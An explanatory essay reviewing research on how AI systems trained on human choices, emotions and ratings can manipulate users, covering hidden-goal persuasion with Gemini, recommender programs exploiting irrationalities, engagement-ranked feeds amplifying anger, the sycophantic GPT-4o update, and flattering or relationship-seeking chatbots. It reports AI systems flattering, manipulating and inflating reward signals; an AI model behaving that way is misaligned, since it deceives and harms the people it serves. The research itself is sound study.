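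Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. The model could change both beliefs and behavior when it had a hidden goal. But how often it used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how much people changed, so a company can't estimate the effect on its users just by counting those tactics in transcripts.

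### A model of the costs

These experiments use different scales, so we can't tell from them whether choices, feelings or statements are easiest to manipulate. A small model with invented numbers can still illustrate how the difficulty of manipulating a signal should affect the weight we give it.

Suppose a system maximizes a weighted sum of signals, with weights that add up to 1. Inflating signal i by an amount m costs the system cᵢ × m² ÷ 2, so each further bit of inflation costs more than the last. The system gains wᵢ × m from the inflation, where wᵢ is the signal's weight. It keeps going until another small increase would cost as much as it gains, which happens when

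m = wᵢ ÷ cᵢ

This adds wᵢ × m, or wᵢ² ÷ cᵢ, to the total score. The sum of these amounts over all the signals is the total distortion, which is how much manipulation raises the score.

Distortion is lowest when each signal's weight is proportional to how hard the signal is to manipulate. With difficulties of 1, 2 and 5, the best weights are 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8, and the distortion is 0.125. Equal weights give 0.189.

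A designer who considered only accuracy, and ignored manipulation, could do much worse. Suppose that the signal that is easiest to manipulate is also the most accurate when no one manipulates it, and that the signals' random errors are independent, with variances of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The usual statistical rule weights each signal in proportion to 1 divided by its variance, which gives 5/8 of the weight to the most easily manipulated signal and 2/8 and 1/8 to the other two.

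| Weights | Distortion | Variance of the random error |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to cost | 0.125 | 0.425 |
| Equal | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| Proportional to accuracy | 0.425 | 0.125 |

The symmetry comes from the numbers chosen, but accuracy and resistance to manipulation conflict whenever the most accurate signals are easy to manipulate. Which matters more depends partly on how long the system will run, because independent random errors average out over many readings while the distortion from manipulation remains. A researcher who asks a question once, with no stake in the answer, can reasonably go by accuracy, but a company that trains a system on millions of ratings has more reason to consider how easily they can be manipulated.

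How hard each signal is to manipulate also depends on the system. A more persuasive model can change what people say with less effort, so a weighting of behavior, affect and verbal report that was sensible for one model may be bad for its successor.

### Knowing people's weaknesses

Learning how people make mistakes makes it easier to manipulate them, and many value-learning methods try to learn this. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that this knowledge is dangerous. A system that has learned only a person's irrationalities can exploit them without offering anything in return, whereas one that has learned only her values has to offer her something she values to achieve its goal.

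In one simulated example, a program recommends one video a day to a user from 1,000 options. Each video has five features related to the user's preferences, such as its story, and five related to her irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. She is more likely to finish a video that matches both, but only the match with her preferences benefits her.

A program that knew everything about its users and tried to get them to finish videos succeeded 77% of the time. Its users averaged about −2.4 points of value per video, where 0 is the value they would have got from doing something else. A program that chose the videos users would value most got them to finish only 46% of the time, but gave them about 3 points per video.

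Gorman and Armstrong also simulated programs that began with partial information. One given only preferences did the least harm at first, and one given only irrationalities did the most. As data came in on what users finished, both learned the missing information and ended up close to the program that had full information.

They conclude that it is better for AI to learn people's values directly than to learn their biases and infer their values from behavior. This is a serious objection to the method of Evans and colleagues, because a donut company could use a model that explains why someone gave in to donuts to decide where to open its next shop.

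But the simulation gives at least as much reason to worry about the programs' objective. All the harmful programs were trying to get users to finish videos, and the one that started with only users' preferences soon learned to exploit users anyway. Leaving irrationalities out of the initial data only delayed the harm. An assistant also needs to know about some of a user's weaknesses to be useful. For example, it can't suggest leaving the charger in the kitchen unless it knows that the user has trouble putting the phone down in bed.

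It is unclear how much personal knowledge helps a model persuade someone in conversation. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* warns that a model could tailor its arguments to a user's biases and emotional vulnerabilities. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, though, personalization added only 0.43 points on average. Those models had a person's opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions details such as age and political party. The experiments didn't test an assistant with far more information, such as one that has read someone's messages for three years.

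### Do several signals protect against manipulation?

It seems harder to fake a person's choices, feelings and words together than to fake one of them. The model supports this if each signal takes separate effort to move. Suppose the system's reward is the lowest of the three signals, and all three start at the same level. The system then has to inflate them equally, and if their difficulties are 1, 2 and 5, it inflates each by 0.125. The best weighted sum gives the same result, but using the lowest signal doesn't require the designer to know the difficulties.

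The protection is weaker when the signals start at different levels. The woman already taps for another clip and objects mainly in words. A system rewarded on the lowest signal can therefore raise its reward by changing only what she says, perhaps by telling her that everyone needs time to unwind.

Adjusting the weights can fail completely to reduce distortion when one action moves all three signals. Suppose an action raises each signal by m and takes c × m² ÷ 2 in total effort. Because the weights add up to 1, the system gains m under any weighting, so the distortion is always 1 ÷ c, or 0.5 if c is 2.

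A conversation with an AI can change both behavior and verbal report. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions by entering their name and email address on a separate website. In the larger of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points and stated support for the petition by 0.15 standard deviations.

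Some other results are more encouraging. The approaches that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures, and the correlations between the two effects were close to zero (0.05 and 0.18). Giving people information about the issue was the most effective approach for changing opinions and the least effective for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who had. So the averages don't show that a conversation usually changed both signals in the same person, and a mismatch between someone's words and actions could still reveal that a system had influenced one or the other.

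However, the correlations come from only 15 and 8 experimental conditions, so they are imprecise. Even the approach that did worst on signatures raised signing by 16.2 points. A system could manipulate both signals with one method if that method works well enough on each, even if it isn't the best for both.

Using several signals together gives no protection against a change in the values themselves. Once Bob believes conspiracy theories, he clicks on them, enjoys them and says he wants more. An assistant that is more confident when the signals agree will be most confident about Bob after his values have changed for the worse.

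It helps more to keep some evidence out of the system's reach. In the model, the system does not inflate a signal that has no weight, so a company could train a system on ratings and check it another way, such as by asking users a month later whether they regret the time they spent. If the company then keeps whichever version does best on the check, it has begun to reward that signal too. Statements from before the system had any influence, such as what the woman said at lunch before she installed the app, are also useful. They can show that she has changed, but she may have had good reasons to.

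### What EU law prohibits

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation by AI systems. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

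Akbulut and colleagues point out that this defines the offense largely by its outcome. They also measure manipulative attempts, because an attempt can wrong a person even when it fails, and small harms to many people can add up to a large one for society.

The Act separately bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, but not from the content of what someone writes. Emotion recognition in other settings is generally legal, subject to other rules.

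An app that read the woman's face in bed would therefore not break the ban on emotion recognition. If it used what it learned to deceive her into staying awake, the ban on manipulation might apply, but a regulator would have to show significant harm. A slow change in her values would be even harder to prosecute, because by the end she might side with the company.

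## What happens when AI systems learn from these signals

Suppose the company behind the video app wants only to make its users happy, and takes longer viewing as a sign that it has succeeded. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that such a company can still make people worse off. They compare it to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips and refills the bowl. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could refill it without this worry.

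### Three sessions of the same length

In their model, two systems share control of what a person does on an app. The reflective system decides whether to open the app. It benefits from items at first, and after each one there is a probability q that it would benefit from another. Once it has had enough, it gets no benefit from further items. The impulsive system responds only to the item on the screen. With probability p, an item hooks it, and the person goes on to the next without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective system decides whether to continue.

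The expected number of items in a session is

1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

The first term counts the items that the person wanted on reflection. The second counts the items that the person then keeps consuming on impulse, which only use up time they could have spent on something else. Suppose each wanted item brings a net gain of 1 and each unwanted item a loss of 1.

| q | p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Length | Worth to the person |
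|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 5 | −1 |

A company that looked only at average session length would rate all three rows equally. More detailed records of length wouldn't separate the last two, because swapping q and p leaves the probability of every session length unchanged. Even from a million sessions, the company couldn't tell whether people were gaining 3 or losing 1.

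Kleinberg and his co-authors hope that formal models will help designers "invert" behavior, or work back from what people do to what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this can't be done from behavior alone. The engagement model already makes a normative assumption of the kind their theorem shows is necessary, because it treats the reflective system's preferences as the person's own. Inversion still fails because session length depends on two unknowns. Other kinds of data can help with this problem, unlike the one in the theorem.

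The session worth −1 should rarely happen in the model. The reflective system knows how easily the person gets hooked, and if it expects a loss, it doesn't open the app. Such a session could begin only if she misjudged the app, or if a friend's message put a clip in front of her before she had decided anything. This produces a strange pattern when a company makes its clips steadily harder to put down. With q fixed at 0.5:

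| p | Length | Worth to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 0, because she no longer opens the app | 0 |

Judged by how long a user stays on the app, every change looks like an improvement until she quits. She stays longest at the setting where the app is worth nothing to her.

Better clips are often more gripping, so session length and benefit to the viewer can rise together up to a point. Sessions can also get longer and worse even if no one is watching compulsively, as when a company replaces one short instructional video with a long series.

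Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to find out which kind of content an app has. The company could ask people to rate sessions and see whether longer ones get better ratings, or ask how long they had meant to stay. It could count visitors as well as minutes, since longer sessions with fewer people opening the app are a warning sign. It could also insert breaks between clips, which would give people who were merely hooked a chance to leave, while those who still wanted to watch would carry on. If many people leave at each break, that suggests that p is high. The time limits that participants in the phone study set for themselves are similar evidence.

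All these checks favor the reflective system. That seems right for potato chips, but the model would have classified Emily's growing restlessness with chemistry as an impulse to overcome. The model also leaves out habit, which accounted for much of the overuse in the phone study.

### Twitter's feed

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter's feed, which ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for two minutes. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts they followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's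 emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings usually vary).

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

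Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so judged by behavior it was a success. When asked, people slightly favored the algorithm's selection of tweets in general but disfavored its selection of political tweets.

The evidence from affect was mixed. The algorithm's tweets made readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected the tweets to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, because a company presumably keeps whatever brings people back. Judging the algorithm by happiness alone would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from judging it by anger alone. The algorithm's tweets also made readers feel worse about their political opponents.

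The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty. These tweets were happier in tone than those in Twitter's feed and less angry, sad, anxious and partisan. They also contained less hostility between political groups, but almost entirely because the new feed left out tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on her own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. People apparently dislike hostility mainly when they are its target, so a feed that follows their stated preferences could be both more pleasant and more one-sided.

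A small change greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. When several tweets tied for a place in the feed, the researchers chose those without hostility toward the other side instead of choosing at random. But they based this rule on their own judgement about what is good for a society, not on readers' ratings.

An earlier study of Facebook by Amanda Agan and others found the reverse. Ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did. Perhaps people favor their own race or religion partly by reflex and would rather not, but favor their own political side on purpose. If so, asking people what they want will correct the racial or religious bias but not the political one.

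The Twitter result has limits. Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and rating about twenty tweets in a row is tiring. The stated-preference feed also had only about twenty tweets to draw on, roughly half of which the engagement algorithm had chosen. Readers might have picked civil tweets from political opponents if the pool had been larger.

Engagement also conflicts with people's general values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied the same site, now called X. According to Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), they surveyed 715 users on 19 values, from humility to hedonism, and compared the answers with the posts in each person's feeds. The algorithm was more likely to select posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that fitted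 them. People often reply to posts that offend them, and the algorithm responds to angry replies by showing them more such posts.

That doesn't prove people were getting posts they would rather not see. Someone who ranks humility first might still enjoy reading a boastful billionaire's posts. What people say about particular posts is better evidence of what they want to read, and in the earlier audit those statements slightly favored the algorithm overall.

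One remedy is to let users choose the values that shape their feeds. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that users with these controls could build feeds that reflected the values they wanted and differed substantially from engagement-based feeds. Stanford researchers have released a browser extension that reorders feeds by chosen values, though they warn that it could merely echo people's tastes.

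A company that measured only time on the site wouldn't have discovered the problem by waiting, because it wanted the extra time. It's also unclear whether asking people later would work better than asking them at once. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) describes research on nearly 5,000 X users in which turning on the algorithmic feed appeared to make political opinions more conservative. The effect persisted after people went back to a chronological feed. Studies of Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months had found no significant effect on hostility between political groups, so such changes may depend on the platform or on what researchers measure. But if a feed does change people's opinions, the posts they later say they want will partly reflect the feed's influence.

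### The GPT-4o update

Chatbot companies can ask users directly whether an answer was good. In April 2025, OpenAI began to rely more on this feedback when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, and that the result depends on the weight given to each.

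This signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI thinks that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing with them more than is warranted). In terms of the cost model, the company had given more weight to a signal that was easy to inflate.

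OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Such user trials track ratings, side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use, so they combine statements with choices. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Their more definite complaints were about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. The tests OpenAI required before release did not cover it either. The company therefore had to choose between favorable results and a few testers' unease, and it relied on the results.

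OpenAI began releasing the new model on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The testers first noticed the failure as a feeling they couldn't fully explain. They knew OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave and were judging the model against it, not reporting how much they enjoyed using it, so their feeling differed somewhat from the kind a camera could pick up from ordinary users.

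A longer trial might have helped, since a few days of general use were enough to reveal the problem. But general use also involved far more people, so we can't tell whether the extra days or the extra users revealed it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

In that first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account published days later, it added that it would be willing to block a release because of testers' concerns even when user trials looked good. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction is a good remedy if people eventually get tired of flattery, but if they don't, the willingness to block a release matters more.

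### How people rate flattery

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what flattery does to people who ask for advice. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer at fault in every post, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

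The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in such a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

| Effect of a supportive reply, compared with a critical one | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
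|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the supportive replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They had more trust in the chatbot that gave these replies, and in the real conflicts they said they were 13% more likely to come back to it. They often described it as "objective" or "fair". Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply, but the reply was just as persuasive.

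Users' judgments of the chatbot hid the problem, but their answers about the person they had quarreled with revealed it. This evidence is convincing for the imagined disputes, where outsiders had agreed on who was at fault. It is less convincing for the real ones, because some of those participants may have been in the right and owed no apology. The experiments also compared a supportive chatbot with a critical one, so part of the difference could come from the critical chatbot making people feel unduly guilty.

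In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) addressed that last problem by including a neutral chatbot. They also followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations where uncritical support could do harm, so the effects may be larger than in ordinary use.

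The flattering chatbot's ratings didn't drop much over repeated conversations, which suggests that people didn't tire much of the flattery. People continued to find this chatbot more helpful than the neutral one and to feel better after talking with it. They also felt increasingly understood by it, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives, rating their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. They didn't spend less time with others. The researchers attribute the difference to friends and family seeming less understanding next to a chatbot that always seemed to understand. A separate experiment with 1,099 people found no sign that one conversation with the chatbot turned users against the people they complained about. The difference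 in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned it as an exploratory measure, so the finding needs repeating.

Giving people a direct choice didn't steer them away from flattery. In one of the group's other experiments, participants said they valued emotional support and validation more from someone close to them than from an AI. But when another 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful. A company that let users choose a chatbot's personality and followed the majority would therefore end up with a flattering one.

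### A month with a friendly chatbot

A chatbot can also appeal to people by acting like a friend. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how people's liking for such a chatbot changes over time and whether their attachment to it changes in the same way.

The researchers began with Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download. They identified a pattern in its internal activity that accompanies relationship-seeking behavior: joking, expressing emotion, claiming to have had personal experiences, and showing interest in the user. They made five versions, from cold and formal to extremely warm, by adding or subtracting this pattern at different strengths. This gave them finer control than written instructions would have, and participants couldn't talk the chatbot out of its personality.

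In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned which version of the chatbot each person used, whether they discussed emotional or political topics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

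After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, as people had tired somewhat of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. They never found the warm versions more helpful. Moderate warmth appealed to people most, and too much put them off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from Llama's ordinary behavior to the most appealing setting.

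Attachment, by contrast, grew over the month. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. This distress was about 6 points higher with relationship-seeking AI. It rose with every version, faster with the warmer ones, and mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Meanwhile, their sense that the chatbot understood them declined.

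The researchers also wanted evidence that didn't depend on ratings, so at the end they let participants spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and about 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, which suggests more than politeness. But participants weren't randomly assigned to the two trials, and people willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday may differ from those who signed up for one conversation. Relationship-seeking AI didn't produce significantly more goodbyes overall, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those who did, 15.8% felt worse afterwards.

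After a month, people who had used relationship-seeking AI were also about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in the future. A single conversation had no such effect.

The researchers measured liking by how likeable and engaging participants found the chatbot, and wanting by separation distress. They sorted participants by whether each measure had risen or fallen over the month, to see whether liking and wanting diverged within the same person.

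| Change over the month | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liked it more and wanted it more | 45.2% |
| Liked it less but wanted it more | 23.0% |
| Liked it less and wanted it less | 18.1% |
| Liked it more without wanting it more | 13.8% |

The 23.0% look like people becoming dependent on something they enjoy less and less, as in Berridge's account of addiction, but chance could also explain the figure. About a quarter of participants would have landed in that row if both trends had gone up or down at random. The figure also includes users of every version, even the cold ones. And sadness at the end of a conversation is not quite what Berridge meant by wanting, which he studied by watching what his rats pursued.

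The comparison between versions is better evidence. Kirk and her co-authors estimate that relationship-seeking AI produces one additional person with this pattern for every 23 who use it instead of relationship-avoiding AI. The estimate is one in every 11 when people who discussed emotional topics with relationship-seeking AI are compared with people who discussed political topics with relationship-avoiding AI. The first estimate is only moderately secure statistically, but a similar rate among hundreds of millions of users would affect a great many people.

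Attachment to a friend usually comes with some benefit, so the researchers measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the month. Relationship-seeking AI did not measurably improve emotional or social health compared with the colder versions. For emotional health, the estimated effect was zero, with a margin of error narrow enough to rule out all but very small effects over a month. The relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood slightly right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the weeks.

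People assigned to emotional topics ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the emotional group looked about the same and the political group looked better. This second comparison wasn't randomized, but it suggests that people who talked about their feelings may have missed out on a benefit rather than been harmed.

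A company could not have learned all this from any single signal. Early ratings, attachment and interest in future companionship all favored the warm versions. Later ratings showed that much of the appeal had been temporary, and the health questionnaires showed no detectable benefit from the attachment.

### Learning from faces

Learning from facial reactions is the least tested case. There seems to be no published trial of similar length in which a chatbot or feed adapted to its users' expressions, so we have to guess from what other studies found about people's feelings.

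A chatbot that learned from smiles would probably become both warm and flattering, since each made people feel better right after a conversation. What a feed learned from faces would depend on which expressions its designers rewarded. If they rewarded any strong reaction, it would probably favor posts that made people angry, as Twitter's algorithm did. If they rewarded only smiles, it might do better, though the tweets that made readers angrier on average also made them a little happier. These predictions assume that the software reads faces correctly, but the evidence on scowls and polite smiles suggests it often wouldn't.

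Measuring mood for longer might reveal some of the problem, because the mood boost from relationship-seeking AI shrank over the month. But a camera that is on only during conversations with the chatbot would not capture a person's feelings about her friends, and its footage would make it hard to tell sadness about losing the chatbot from sadness about the topic of conversation.

### How much waiting would help

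A company could try to fix these failures by collecting the same ratings later. In the month-long trial, this would have corrected most of the early overestimate, but the warm versions were still 4 points ahead after twenty conversations. A model trained on those later ratings would still learn to be warm, though the reward for warmth would be smaller. If the company instead measured whether people wanted to come back, later measurements would have favored the warm versions more than early ones.

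Waiting three weeks hardly helped with flattery. The two trials also had conflicting results on whether people feel more understood by a chatbot over time, possibly because they changed different things. Jokes and stories about a made-up life get stale, while agreement is about whatever the user has just said, so it can be new each time. The trials also used different models and questions, and both were short, at three or four weeks.

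Asking users whether they regret the time they spent would detect only some failures. The next morning, the woman with the phone may well regret watching sixty clips. But a man whose chatbot has persuaded him that he was right to stop speaking to his brother sees nothing to regret.

Using an AI system can also change people's later choices. In experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to pick an AI over a human for the next such conversation. They chose immediately afterwards, so the shift may not last. But a company that measured success by counting returning users would record the shift as a success straight away, whether or not those people would have been better off calling a friend.

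Asking different questions would probably be more useful than repeating the same one. Cheng's participants revealed the effect of flattery when they said whether they would apologize, and Ibrahim's when they rated their social lives. But both trials relied on reports from the people the chatbot had flattered. Neither asked their friends or relatives, who might have noticed changes that the participants hadn't.
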